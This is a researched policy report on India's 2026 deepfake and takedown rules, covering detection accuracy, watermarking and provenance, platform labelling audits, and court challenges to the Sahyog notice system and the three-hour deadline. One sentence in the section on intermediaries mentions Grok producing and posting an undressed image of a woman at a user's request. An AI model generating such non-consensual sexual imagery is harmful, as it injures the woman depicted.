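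These figures don't show how often platforms meet the three-hour limit. The government counts the addresses it sends and Meta counts the items it restricts, but neither count includes the time between the two. If Meta's systems do act on notices automatically, the company probably meets the limit nearly every time for those notices, but that wouldn't show that its decisions are accurate.

There is even less information about the two-hour limit. SSMIs must publish monthly reports on the complaints they receive and the action they take, but they don't have to publish how long they took to act. The automatic connection to Sahyog carries officials' notices but not victims' complaints, so a woman who reports a fake nude still depends on the platform's ordinary complaint system, where a person or program must recognise what the picture shows within two hours.

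## Can platforms detect and mark deepfakes reliably?

Labelling deepfakes is harder for platforms than responding to a complaint or takedown notice, which already identifies the item. To label them, the largest platforms must check users' declarations across all uploads. They can do this fairly well if an AI company has marked the file and the platform reads the mark. They are much less reliable with unmarked deepfakes, and people who want to deceive have good reason to avoid marks.

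The government hopes technology will do much of this work. On 23 January 2026, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the government on science, published a white paper on what it calls the techno-legal approach. *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"*, a summary by the law firm AMLEGALS, defines this as building legal requirements into the technical design of an AI system. It lists four pillars: automated checks, audit trails, cheap compliance through public infrastructure, and readiness for future technology.

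For deepfakes, this could mean that an image generator adds a machine-readable mark to every picture, and a social network's upload software reads the mark and displays a label. The label wouldn't depend on the user knowing the law or telling the truth. If a file has no mark, software has to judge whether it is a deepfake from the picture or sound alone. According to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*, the white paper lists deepfake abuse among the risks of AI and warns that the use of AI will probably keep outpacing safeguards until such mechanisms work at scale.

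### How classifiers learn to spot fakes

A classifier is a program that scores how likely a file is to be fake. Developers train it on thousands of files they have already labelled real or fake. The program adjusts its internal settings until its scores match the labels, and in the process it learns to detect traces that distinguish the two groups. These include the faint seam where software has pasted a new face into a genuine frame, and the pattern a video generator leaves when it converts its compressed internal version of a scene into pixels.

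Developers don't choose which traces a detection program uses, so it may rely on traces that the next generation of fakes lacks. Many detectors of faked faces were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of genuine footage in which software had altered the faces. Newer generators create the whole frame, so there is no boundary between altered and genuine areas to detect.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors, all trained on the FaceForensics++ dataset, on a new set of 271 real videos of people speaking and 2,420 fakes from seven recent generators. It reported each detector's AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real video. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The nine detectors scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on Celeb-DF++, a collection of face swaps and animated faces, but only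 between 44.0% and 69.7% on the new set. The detector that scored highest on Celeb-DF++ fell to 49.8% on the new set.

Tests on deepfakes from the internet show a similar drop. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists a detector that scored about 99% on laboratory collections and 80–81% on WildDeepfake, a set of fakes found online. Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested detectors on fakes shared on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUROC, a measure of how well they separate real from fake, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

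### Can better training fix this?

Newer training data helps detectors, but unevenly. When Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on clips from a single open generator, it scored at least 93% on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. But it stayed at about 70% on a fourth, Kling, and retraining on clips from a different generator lowered its average score. *SynthForensics* (2026) reports that after training on new synthetic video, seven of nine detectors scored above 99% on material similar to their training data and between 81% and 96% on two less similar sets.

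The best recent result comes from *TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026), which changed the detector's training data by pairing each real frame with an altered "twin". For some twins, the researchers ran the frame through an autoencoder, a program that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and then restored the original pixels in random patches. These twins look the same as the original but carry traces like those that many video generators leave. For others, they blended a slightly altered copy of the frame into the original, which imitates the traces of a face swap. Because the detector sees each twin beside its original, it has to learn the traces of manipulation and can't rely on differences in lighting or subject.

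TwinD reached an average AUROC of 96.3% across 19 datasets, compared with 87.4% for the best of 15 earlier detectors. It scored 95.8% on the DF26 videos, although it had not been trained on output from any of the generators that made them. Two of TwinD's developers also worked on DF26, so a test by another group would be useful, but the improvement appears across datasets from many teams.

The collapse on new generators therefore came largely from outdated training data, and researchers can greatly reduce it. However, TwinD only examines faces, so it would not help with a fake video of a burning train or a collapsed bridge that shows no faces. The next generators may also leave different traces. When Yermakov and colleagues used other autoencoders to make the twins, the average score across 17 generators fell by 3.3 to 6.2 points, and the scores on some generators fell by much more.

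### Compressed videos and unfamiliar languages

A deepfake on WhatsApp has often passed through several phones and apps. Each app may compress the file again, discarding the fine detail that contains many of the traces of AI generation. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, imitated this process with clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. They tested five configurations of AI models that other developers had adapted to detect generated video.

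On average, the models caught 46.0% of the fakes in their original form and 29.9% after one re-encoding. When the researchers also halved the resolution, cut the video to eight frames a second and added an invented news badge, the models caught 1.4%, because they called almost everything real. This combination alters a video more than most sharing does, but the badge, which anyone could add in a minute, lowered the catch rate from 29.9% to 14.0% even without the other two changes.

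Some models also relied on cues that had little to do with the picture. Two versions of a detector called Skyra received a timestamp with each frame. When Liang and colleagues replaced the timestamps with frame numbers, both versions' accuracy, averaged equally over real and fake clips, fell to about 54–55%, little better than guessing.

TwinD holds up better because its training included compressed and blurred images. Noise and reduced resolution, which its developers left out of the training, hurt it more than they hurt the older detectors. It still had the highest average of the six detectors tested on damaged images, though another detector matched it at the strongest level of noise.

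Language creates a similar problem for voice detectors. Much of the standard training material, including the main ASVspoof datasets, is in English. A detector trained on English recordings may mistake an unfamiliar speech sound for a trace of AI, or miss the traces of a voice generator built for Hindi or Tamil. Many Indians also switch between English and another language within a sentence. The video benchmarks don't show how much these problems reduce accuracy, since DF26 has no sound and TwinD covers only visuals. A platform would need to test such a detector separately in each language before relying on it in India.

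### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier gives each item a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the platform flags it. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine pictures. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) showed how much the threshold matters by running twelve detectors on genuine smartphone photographs (9,115 for all but one detector). They set each threshold at the point where the detector would wrongly flag real images as often as it missed fakes.

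With a threshold set on images from older AI tools, a detector called UnivFD flagged only 0.2% of the genuine phone photographs as AI-made. With a threshold set on a 2026 collection of real and AI-made images, it flagged 39.1% of the same photographs. The twelve detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the photographs at the newer threshold. None exceeded an AUROC of 62.4% on the 2026 collection, so changing the threshold would not make them reliable. The photographs came almost entirely from phones released before 2021, and those with location data were mostly from Europe, North America and East Asia. The results are therefore a poor guide to how detectors would perform on photographs from new phones or from India.

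Even a much better detector can be wrong about most of the items it flags, because most uploads are genuine. Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads, of which 1%, or 100,000, are synthetic. Its detector catches 95% of the synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. These numbers are illustrative. The detector would correctly flag 95,000 synthetic items and wrongly flag 495,000 of the 9.9 million real ones, so only about 16% of its 590,000 flags would be right.

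The result improves quickly if the detector wrongly flags fewer real items and still catches 95% of the synthetic ones:

| Real items wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95,000 | 495,000 | 16% |
| 1% | 95,000 | 99,000 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |

A platform can't move down the table just by raising its threshold, because that reduces false alarms but also misses more fakes. The starting assumptions are also generous. If the scores of real and fake items follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real items has an AUROC of about 99%, which is higher than TwinD's average. The best detector that von Stryk and Keuper tested caught only 13.5% of AI images when it wrongly flagged 5% of real ones. In the example, that would mean 13,500 correct flags and 495,000 false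 ones, so less than 3% of the flags would be right.

A detector's flags are also more likely to be right when a larger share of uploads is synthetic. If that share rose from 1% to 10%, the original detector would produce 950,000 correct flags and 450,000 false ones, so 68% of its flags would be right. The same software could therefore work tolerably on a site full of AI art and badly in a family messaging group.

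Every day, Indian users post about ten times as many items on Meta's platforms as the example assumes. No company could have people check millions of flags a day, so the harm from wrong flags depends on what the platform does with them. Asking the uploader "Did you use AI?" does little harm if the flag is wrong. But a false label on a genuine recording of a bribe would help the person who took the bribe, and automatic removal would take down lawful posts.

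### Watermarks and signed metadata

Marking avoids much of this guesswork, because the tool that makes a file also records that it did so. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound. In a typical design, one program changes the values of many pixels by amounts too small to see, and a matching program later checks for the pattern and gives a confidence score. Another company's software usually can't read the watermark without the matching program.

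The other method is provenance metadata, which is stored in the file but separately from the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and companies often call its records Content Credentials. The tool that makes a file records how it did so and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the file's contents change. It then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A platform recalculates the hash and uses a public certificate to check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the platform knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since.

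A valid signature does not prove that a picture is truthful, because a camera can also sign a photograph of a staged scene.

C2PA records and watermarks fail in different ways. A screenshot is a new file without the original's C2PA record, but it copies the pixels, so it may keep the watermark. Re-encoding often strips the record too, and if the record survives, its hash no longer matches the file. A watermark can survive moderate compression or cropping because the pattern covers much of the picture, though heavy editing can make it too weak to detect. India's rules forbid services to let users remove the metadata, but a user can still produce a copy without it by taking a screenshot, which doesn't require the service's help.

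Neither method works if the tool never adds a mark. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can choose software that doesn't add one, or delete the code that does. A mark is therefore good evidence that AI made a file, but its absence is not evidence that the file is genuine. A platform that only looked for marks could easily have missed the early face-swapped pictures in the Babydoll Archi case.

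Platforms can combine the methods. TikTok began reading Content Credentials in May 2024, according to MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024). It now also uses creators' declarations, its own detection models and invisible watermarks, according to *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a guide from the marketing company Billo. TikTok adds a watermark to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials, so some trace can remain after the metadata is lost.

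### How often do platforms label marked content?

Indicator, a news site, tested whether platforms label AI content by posting AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, the platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

For a second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 items with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

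Some of the failures began with the tool that generated the content. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to add C2PA metadata to material from its meta.ai site, although Meta helps run the coalition behind that standard. Meta's tool instead used a tag from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. IPTC noted that Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Labelling can therefore work very well when the toolmaker and the platform use the same standard.

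The Washington Post ran a smaller test with a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried Content Credentials. It posted the clip to eight platforms, and none kept the credentials or let users see them, according to the article as reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube showed any indication of the clip's origin. One video can't establish a failure rate, but the result matters for India's rules, which require permanent metadata where technically feasible.

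These audits tested a relatively easy case, because the material came from large companies that had promised to help. Platforms would probably label fraudsters' deepfakes made with open models less often. The audits also don't show how much India's compulsory declarations have improved labelling. The second audit came only weeks after the February amendment took effect, and the government had said it would give platforms time to add labelling technology before enforcing the rules strictly, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech*.

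In 2026, YouTube began to label some undisclosed photorealistic AI content automatically (Satish M, 2026, *AI Labels Everywhere*). By November, X was testing automatic detection and tagging of AI posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). On 2 December, Meta said that Instagram and Facebook would limit the reach of realistic AI content they detected if its creator had not disclosed it. Creators can add an AI label or ask for a review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*).

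Meta's approach suits an imperfect detector because flagged posts stay online and a person can reverse a wrong flag. But it will only affect the fakes that Meta finds. A new audit that included unmarked deepfakes and genuine photographs would show whether detection has improved since Instagram's poor result in March, and how many users it wrongly flags.

### India's detection projects

The IndiaAI Mission selected three deepfake detection projects in October 2025. IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras are working on Saakshya, which uses several AI agents to examine suspected fakes. IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's state forensic service are developing AI Vishleshak to detect audio-visual deepfakes and forged handwritten signatures. IIT Kharagpur's project aims to detect cloned voices in real time.

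The projects address real gaps. Two of the main weaknesses of existing classifiers are that they struggle with unfamiliar material and can be deliberately fooled, and AI Vishleshak's stated aims include addressing both. A given false-alarm rate would also do less damage in a forensic service than on a social network, because the service examines a small number of suspicious files, a much larger share of which may be fake, and an expert can look at other evidence before reaching a conclusion. A real-time voice detector could help with fraudulent phone calls, which labels on social media posts don't cover.

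The mission could still get a good detector despite its small budget for safety projects. Yermakov and colleagues trained TwinD on only 38,211 stored images, and each of its three training runs took about an hour on a single AI chip. Collecting recordings in India's many languages and testing against new generators every few months may well cost more than the computing. A platform deciding whether to use one of the Indian detectors would need to know the detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate for each language, measured on clips that people have already compressed and forwarded.

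## Does the three-hour deadline endanger lawful speech, and what have the courts said?

A platform that receives an official notice doesn't need detection software to find the clip, because the officer has already identified it, but it has to decide whether the officer is right. Critics of India's rules argue that three hours is too short for that. Their argument is strong for disputed political material and much weaker for investment fraud and sexual images. None of the main court cases of 2026 has produced a ruling on the three-hour limit. Several concern older parts of the notice system, and the Supreme Court has halted most of those.

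### How could a deadline remove lawful posts?

A reviewer needs only a minute to recognise a fake advertisement in which the finance minister promises to multiply people's savings. Checking a recording of a politician accusing colleagues of corruption may take days and still not settle whether it is real. In the Tamil Nadu case of 2023, independent experts disagreed about one of the two recordings they examined. If today's rules had applied and an officer had sent a notice calling both recordings fabrications, a platform would have had three hours to accept that claim or risk losing its safe harbour.

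The government replies that deepfakes also do their damage within hours. *Vikas Vijay Nair Versus State of Gujarat & Ors* (2026), a Gujarat High Court order of 10 April, records the Home Ministry's argument that AI deepfakes, bot networks and encrypted platforms spread unlawful content at a scale and speed that threaten public order, individual rights and financial security. Officers must also give the platform reasons, cite a law and list the content's exact address. But those details mainly help a reviewer check the form of the notice, such as the officer's rank and the statute. Even a well-written notice can't settle whether a recording is genuine or an accusation is true.

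Officials also complain that platforms use questions to delay. Gujarat told the court that companies repeatedly asked for information they already had and claimed they couldn't find links that still worked. A short deadline discourages such tactics, but it also hurts a company with a genuine question, because the deadline doesn't pause while the company waits for an answer.

A platform that thinks a notice is wrong can refuse it and defend the post in court. Gujarat's advocate general relied on this when he said section 79 allocates liability and is not a power to block content. But the state also submitted that the section "forces compliance with takedown orders", which is close to what the critics say. The state proposed a further rule barring platforms from citing their own content policies to refuse or delay compliance.

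Some platforms do leave posts up after receiving notices. According to the Home Ministry's figures in the Gujarat High Court order, one company, apparently X, received notices about 1,160 web addresses between 2024 and early 2026 and disabled 864 of them, about three-quarters. It formally answered only 13 of the 94 notices, so the figures don't show whether it judged the other 296 addresses lawful or just ignored them. Nearly all the notices also predate the three-hour limit.

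A company that removes a lawful post, by contrast, keeps its safe harbour, and the user who posted it has few ways to hold the company accountable for a mistake. The Delhi High Court has held that a user can't bring a writ petition, the usual way to enforce constitutional rights against the state, to make Meta restore a blocked Instagram account. The judge reasoned that Instagram does not perform a public function, as Jha reported in *Instagram account block by Meta has to be challenged*. The user must instead bring an ordinary civil suit, which few people would do over a single video.

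The government can point to other checks, including the minimum rank for officers, the monthly review of notices and the user's right to complain to the platform. None of these sets a deadline for restoring a wrongly removed post. Gujarat itself suggested requiring platforms to restore content without delay if a committee reviewed it and found nothing objectionable.

Authors can use these remedies only if they know about the takedown order. The rules don't require anyone to tell them, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). By August, journalists, political parties and activists were increasingly losing posts this way, with little transparency or legal recourse, according to Singh's *Bid to eliminate the messenger*. MeitY's advisory of 2 December partly addresses this by asking platforms to pass notices on, but they don't have to comply. Secrecy can be justified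 in a criminal investigation, since a fraudster who sees the notice may destroy evidence. That reason rarely applies to a satirist, who will notice the missing post anyway.

Returning to the 36-hour limit would therefore solve only part of the problem. Platforms would have more time to examine a difficult notice, but they would still have little to gain from contesting it, and authors would still have no clear right to see it.

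The government does not appear to have consulted the public on the shorter limit. The October 2025 draft dealt with labelling and did not propose changing the 36-hour limit, which fits CCIA's complaint about a lack of consultation. A consultation might not have changed the three-hour limit, but it would have let publishers and platforms suggest exceptions, such as a longer limit for political speech or a pause while an officer answers a platform's question.

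### Have officials had lawful posts removed?

Many people say that platforms have removed their lawful posts, but a court or another outside party has to establish that a removal was wrong. The clearest such finding since February comes from the Punjab and Haryana High Court, which ruled on 5 October in *Haryana 24 News Network v. Union of India*. On 21 August, the superintendent of police in Yamuna Nagar, a district of Haryana, had sent Facebook a notice to disable the news company's page. Police said that one of the company's directors was accused of extortion and was using the page to intimidate the victim.

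Justice Tribhuvan Dahiya set the notice aside because a superintendent ranks below a deputy inspector general, the lowest police rank that may send one. The state argued that the superintendent held delegated authority but could not name a provision allowing the delegation, according to Bar and Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*. The judge ordered the page restored within 24 hours, as Mehta reported in *Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders*.

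The court did not decide that everything on the page was lawful. The case is still worrying, because an officer's rank is one of the few things in a notice that a reviewer can check in minutes. Yet the page was still blocked when the court ruled, more than six weeks after the notice, which suggests that Meta either did not check the rank or complied anyway. More time would probably not have helped in either case, so the ruling supports the critics' argument about incentives better than their argument about the short deadline.

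Justice Dahiya also held that when the authorities send a notice to the platform, they must give the user a copy. The rules don't state this duty, but he read it into them as a requirement of natural justice, the legal principle that public bodies must act fairly and tell people the case against them. He rejected the state's argument that the company should first use Facebook's complaint system, partly because the state had never given the company a copy of the notice.

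It is not entirely clear which notices this duty covers. Bar and Bench quoted the judge as referring to Rule 3(2), which deals with users' complaints to platforms. But the minimum police rank comes from Rule 3(1)(d), and LiveLaw's *Social Media Users Must Be Given Copy Of Govt Intimation To Intermediary* (2026) lists the case under section 79(3)(b). The reasoning fits official notices, so other courts will probably read the ruling as covering those. The ruling carries most weight in Punjab, Haryana and Chandigarh, which are under this High Court. Judges elsewhere may follow it or disagree.

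The ruling helps authors challenge a removal more than prevent one. An author who receives a copy at 23:00, when the platform does, has at most three hours to persuade the platform to keep the post. The judge did not require a hearing before removal, and the case was not about the deadline.

Other complaints have not led to a similar finding. *Can State Take Down Your Post Without Hearing?* (Unnikrishnan, 2026) reports that the Facebook page of Molitics, a digital news platform, became unavailable throughout India on 29 March, and that Molitics went to the Delhi High Court. Even if some of a page's posts are unlawful, blocking the whole page hides years of reporting that nobody has complained about and stops the publisher from reaching the page's Indian followers with new posts.

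### The challenges to automated blocking

Two petitions filed in Delhi in November concern posts that software removed, apparently without a separate official notice for each one. They target Rule 4(4), which requires the largest platforms to search for copies of removed content. The February 2026 amendment rewrote that rule, so these cases challenge the amendment more directly than the better-known cases about official notices do.

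One petitioner, the legal news service LiveLaw, wants Instagram to restore two short videos about Supreme Court proceedings. It also objects to mandatory automated blocking under the IT Rules. On 19 November the Delhi High Court issued notice, asking the other parties to respond, according to LiveLaw (2026). Issuing notice does not mean that the court has accepted LiveLaw's account. But reporting on court hearings is normally lawful, so Meta and the government will need a good explanation for why the videos disappeared.

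The other petitioner is Manu Jain, who runs social media for the youth wing of the Congress party. He alleges that Meta used the name and photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, as keywords for restricting posts. His evidence is a set of notices that party members received between 29 September and 23 November. Jha's *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* reports that the blocked posts included a wedding invitation to Gandhi, birthday wishes between party workers and tributes to a former prime minister. Each notice attributed the restriction to an automated system that Meta had set up to comply with the IT Rules.

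These examples are good evidence that the system has blocked harmless posts, if the petition describes them correctly. Meta restored a post about Gandhi's lecture at the University of Chicago on the day it was blocked, apparently to correct a mistake. The allegation about keywords is harder to prove. Jain collected blocked posts from Congress workers, many of whose posts probably show or mention Gandhi anyway. Testing the allegation would require comparing the blocked posts with similar ones that stayed online.

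A possible, less deliberate explanation is that Meta removed one post with a particular photograph of Gandhi after an official notice, and its software then matched every other post that used the same photograph, including a birthday greeting. Rule 4(4) requires platforms to find information that is "exactly identical", but it is unclear whether that means the whole post or just the image in it.

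What the court should do depends on whether Meta is blocking more than the rule requires. If it is, the court could leave the rule in place and tell the government to clarify it, or Meta could fix its software. If the rule requires platforms to block a photograph regardless of the words around it, the rule itself is at fault. A journalist who reposts a deepfake to explain that it is fake would face the same problem, because the software may check only the copied clip.

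### Two ways to remove a post

Much of the litigation is about whether officials should use blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act or notices under section 79(3)(b) and Rule 3(1)(d). *India dispatch* (JURIST, 2025) calls the notices a parallel mechanism for blocking. The table uses Gujarat's description of section 69A, which appears in the Gujarat High Court order.

| | Section 69A | Section 79(3)(b) and Rule 3(1)(d) |
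|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Orders the platform to block | Puts safe harbour at risk if the platform does not remove |
| Grounds | Sovereignty and integrity of India, defence, state security, foreign relations, public order, or incitement to certain related offences | Content that any law prohibits |
| Who decides | A committee drawn from several ministries makes a recommendation, and the IT secretary approves it | A single authorised officer |
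| Hearing | For the author or the platform, where feasible | Not required |
| Urgent cases | Immediate blocking, with committee review within 48 hours | Three hours, as in every other case |
| Later review | Periodic, by a separate committee | Monthly, by a senior officer |

In *HC notice to govt on X plea against content blocking orders*, Tripathi reports X's argument that officials use the notices to avoid the safeguards in section 69A, and that the Sahyog portal has no basis in the statute. The government answers that the notices and section 69A serve different purposes, because a notice only tells a platform about unlawful content and leaves it to face the legal consequences if it does nothing. The government is right about the legal form, but for the person who wrote the post the practical result is the same. Nobody in India can open it, and the procedure has fewer checks.

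The stronger reason for preferring notices is that section 69A covers too few subjects. A forged speech intended to start a riot would qualify because it threatens public order. A fake nude of a teacher or a cloned voice that sells a fraudulent investment usually would not, because neither threatens public order or the security of the state. Speed is a weak reason, since officials can block content immediately under section 69A in urgent cases and have the committee review the case afterwards.

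If the courts told officials to use only section 69A, victims of these deepfakes would lose official notices as a remedy, but they could still complain to the platform or seek a court order. The critics' argument fits political speech best, where the grounds in section 69A often apply and an official may have an interest in the outcome.

Section 69A also protects authors less in practice than on paper. The government's 2009 blocking rules require requests and actions under the section to be kept confidential, and officials decide when a hearing is feasible. A film critic who learns only that X restricted a post at MeitY's request can hardly use the right to a hearing.

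### What did the Supreme Court decide in 2015?

Both sides rely on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court's leading judgment on online speech. In March 2015 the court struck down section 66A of the IT Act, which had made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" or annoying messages online. It upheld the blocking power in section 69A because its grounds were narrow and its procedure had safeguards.

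The court kept section 79(3)(b) but narrowed its meaning. A platform loses its protection only if it fails to act on a court order or on a notification from the government or one of its agencies. A private complaint isn't enough, because the judges thought companies like Google and Facebook couldn't decide which of millions of requests were legitimate. The order or notification must also concern a subject on which Article 19(2) of the Constitution permits limits on free speech, such as public order, decency, defamation or incitement to an offence.

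X reads the judgment as requiring removals to follow section 69A, according to the law firm JSA (2025). Gujarat reads it as allowing either a court order or a lawful government notification. The government has the better argument on this point, since the court expressly mentioned notifications. But the court was explaining when a platform loses its protection, and it did not discuss a national system in which police forces send tens of thousands of notices a month through a portal. Rule 3(1)(d) may also go too far, because it covers content that any law prohibits, and some of those laws may be unrelated to the subjects in Article 19(2).

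The judgment also raises a question about the two-hour limit for complaints from people shown in deepfakes, because these are private complaints. The 2015 judges' worry has less force for nude images, which a platform can usually recognise without legal advice. Impersonation is harder to judge, since a politician could use the same complaint process against a parody. The main 2026 cases do not address that question.

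### How the Karnataka High Court read the judgment

X sued after receiving a series of notices under Rule 3(1)(d) through Sahyog. DigiPub, an association of 92 digital news publishers, asked to join the case in support of X, according to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*. On 24 September 2025, Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed X's petition and refused DigiPub's request.

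The judge held that *Shreya Singhal* concerned the 2011 intermediary rules, since replaced, and so did not automatically apply to the 2021 rules. He also held that X could not rely on the right to free speech in Article 19, because that right belongs to citizens and X is a foreign company. He upheld the notice system, including the portal.

His treatment of *Shreya Singhal* is open to question. The Supreme Court was interpreting section 79(3)(b) of the Act, which Parliament has not changed. The rules did change in 2021, but rules can't give officials more power than the Act allows. The point about citizenship is stronger, but it only limits who can make the free speech argument, and an Indian comedian or publisher still can.

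Justice Nagaprasanna did not rule on whether three hours is enough. At the time of his judgment, platforms still had 36 hours, and the government had not yet required police notices to come from senior officers. Officials can cite the ruling in support of Sahyog, as the Home Ministry did in Gujarat, but not as approval of the shorter deadline.

### Why the Supreme Court halted the challenges

X appealed to a larger bench of the same High Court, and DigiPub appealed against its exclusion. In February 2026, the comedian Kunal Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani filed petitions in the Bombay High Court. They asked the court to dismantle the Sahyog portal and challenged an amendment to Rule 3(1)(d), according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. The amendment was probably the October 2025 one, which set out who may send notices,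 because the three-hour limit only appeared in the month they filed.

On 22 July the Supreme Court stayed all four cases at the government's request. Its order, *Union of India & Anr. Versus Digipub News India Foundation & Ors* (2026), gives no reasons. The order stops the High Courts from hearing the cases but does not suspend the rules, so officials can still send notices and platforms must still act on them within three hours. On 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned the two petitions before it indefinitely because of the stay.

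The government wants the Supreme Court to hear the four cases itself, together with an older dispute about a government fact-check unit. An earlier amendment to the IT Rules barred users from posting information about the central government that the unit had identified as false. The Bombay High Court struck down the amendment, citing *Shreya Singhal*. The government argues that the Bombay and Karnataka courts have read that 2015 judgment in contradictory ways, according to The Tech Trace's *Edition 34*, a newsletter whose author reviewed the petition.

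The Tech Trace objects that the two courts ruled on different questions. The Bombay case was about what users may post, and the Karnataka case was about how platforms must remove unlawful content. A judge could consistently accept both rulings, so the alleged contradiction is not a strong reason for moving the cases. A better argument for a single decision is that platforms run one system for the whole country, but since October a user's right to see a notice may depend on which state's police sent it.

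The disadvantage for the petitioners is delay. If the Supreme Court eventually strikes down Rule 3(1)(d), it will also remove the three-hour limit, which is part of that rule. If the court upholds the power to send notices, it might not consider whether three hours is reasonable unless someone raises that question directly.

### The Gujarat deepfake case

According to Roy, in *Supreme Court stays Gujarat HC case on AI deepfakes*, Vikas Vijay Nair petitioned the Gujarat High Court to make the government write stronger rules against AI-made fakes, particularly those that target constitutional and statutory authorities. The Home Ministry answered that the main problem was patchy compliance by platforms, not a lack of law. It said that 524 intermediaries had already joined Sahyog.

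On 10 April the court asked Meta, Google, X, Reddit and Scribd to respond, and directed them to join the portal and meet the time limits in the meantime. X asked the court to change this direction on 14 August, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In September the Supreme Court stayed further proceedings in this case too. Such a stay does not necessarily cancel an earlier direction, so X may still have to join the portal even though the High Court cannot hear its objection.

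In the case, Gujarat proposed strong takedown procedures for deepfakes that would apply even to items with a disclaimer such as "AI Generated". That makes sense for sexual images, since a label does not help the woman shown. For political satire, it could remove the protection that a comedian gets from honestly labelling a fake speech. The proposal remains only a suggestion from one state government.

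### What would the March 2026 draft change?

The draft amendments that MeitY published on 30 March 2026 are separate from the February rules, and none of the changes described here would alter the three-hour limit. The part most directly about deepfakes is the proposal for a label that stays visible throughout a video, but two other parts matter more for free speech.

One proposal would make the ministry's advisories and other guidance binding on intermediaries. At present, a company can dispute an advisory in court. Under the proposal, the ministry could impose new duties by letter, without publishing a draft or laying the text before Parliament. In March 2024, the ministry demanded that companies get government permission before deploying certain AI models, a demand it later withdrew. If the proposed rule had been in force then, companies might have had to obey.

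The ministry could also use such a power to protect authors. It could make the December advisory on sharing takedown notices enforceable, which would give users throughout India something close to what the Haryana ruling requires. But the ministry could withdraw the advisory with another letter, so amending Rule 3(1)(d) itself would be safer.

The other, which Human Rights Watch opposed, would treat people who post about the news much like registered publishers. Under the IT Rules, online news publishers are expected to follow a code of ethics, and the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting can have content blocked through its own procedure, which JURIST describes as one of the two routes under section 69A. Someone without an editor or a lawyer who regularly posts videos about potholes and local elections could become subject to part of this system.

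The government can reasonably argue that some individual accounts now have larger audiences than newspapers, and that a false report does the same harm whoever posts it. That argument supports rules for very large accounts better than rules for everyone who comments on the news. The existing rules for publishers are also in dispute. JURIST reported that 17 petitions against the 2021 rules were pending before the Delhi High Court by October 2025.

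The package still appeared to be a draft in late August, although MeitY was considering adopting the rule on advisories separately.

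## What could a new law add, and should deepfakes be at its centre?

The IT Rules can't go beyond the IT Act, so MeitY can't use them to make creating a deepfake a crime or to give the person shown a new right to sue. Parliament could do both in a new Act. The present duties bind only intermediaries, and the main sanction is losing safe harbour.

The IT Act has a small general penalty for breaking rules made under it. Section 45 caps it at ₹100,000, and a company may also have to pay up to ₹1 million in compensation to the person affected. Losing a defence in court matters far more to a company the size of Meta.

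### Is an AI tool an intermediary?

It is unclear how far the February duties reach the companies whose software makes deepfakes. When Manish Tewari asked in Parliament in July 2026 whether chatbots count as intermediaries, Prasada replied only that this depends on the service and its functions. Tewari had also asked whether the government would write separate rules for services that create material and those that only host it. Prasada did not promise to do so, and said any new law would go through the normal legislative process, according to Outlook India.

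The answer is defensible, because one company may do several things. X is plainly an intermediary when a user posts a holiday photograph. It is much harder to call Grok an intermediary when a user asked it to undress a woman and its account posted the result, because xAI's software made the picture. But the answer doesn't help a company that needs to know its duties before it releases a tool.

On 20 May 2026 the Calcutta High Court refused an interim order to IndiaMart, an online marketplace that wanted ChatGPT to display its links. The judge thought ChatGPT was probably an "originator" under the IT Act, "an active participant rather than a mere intermediary", because it generates its answers. The court left the final decision to the trial, after expert evidence, according to the law firm JSA's summary, *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026).

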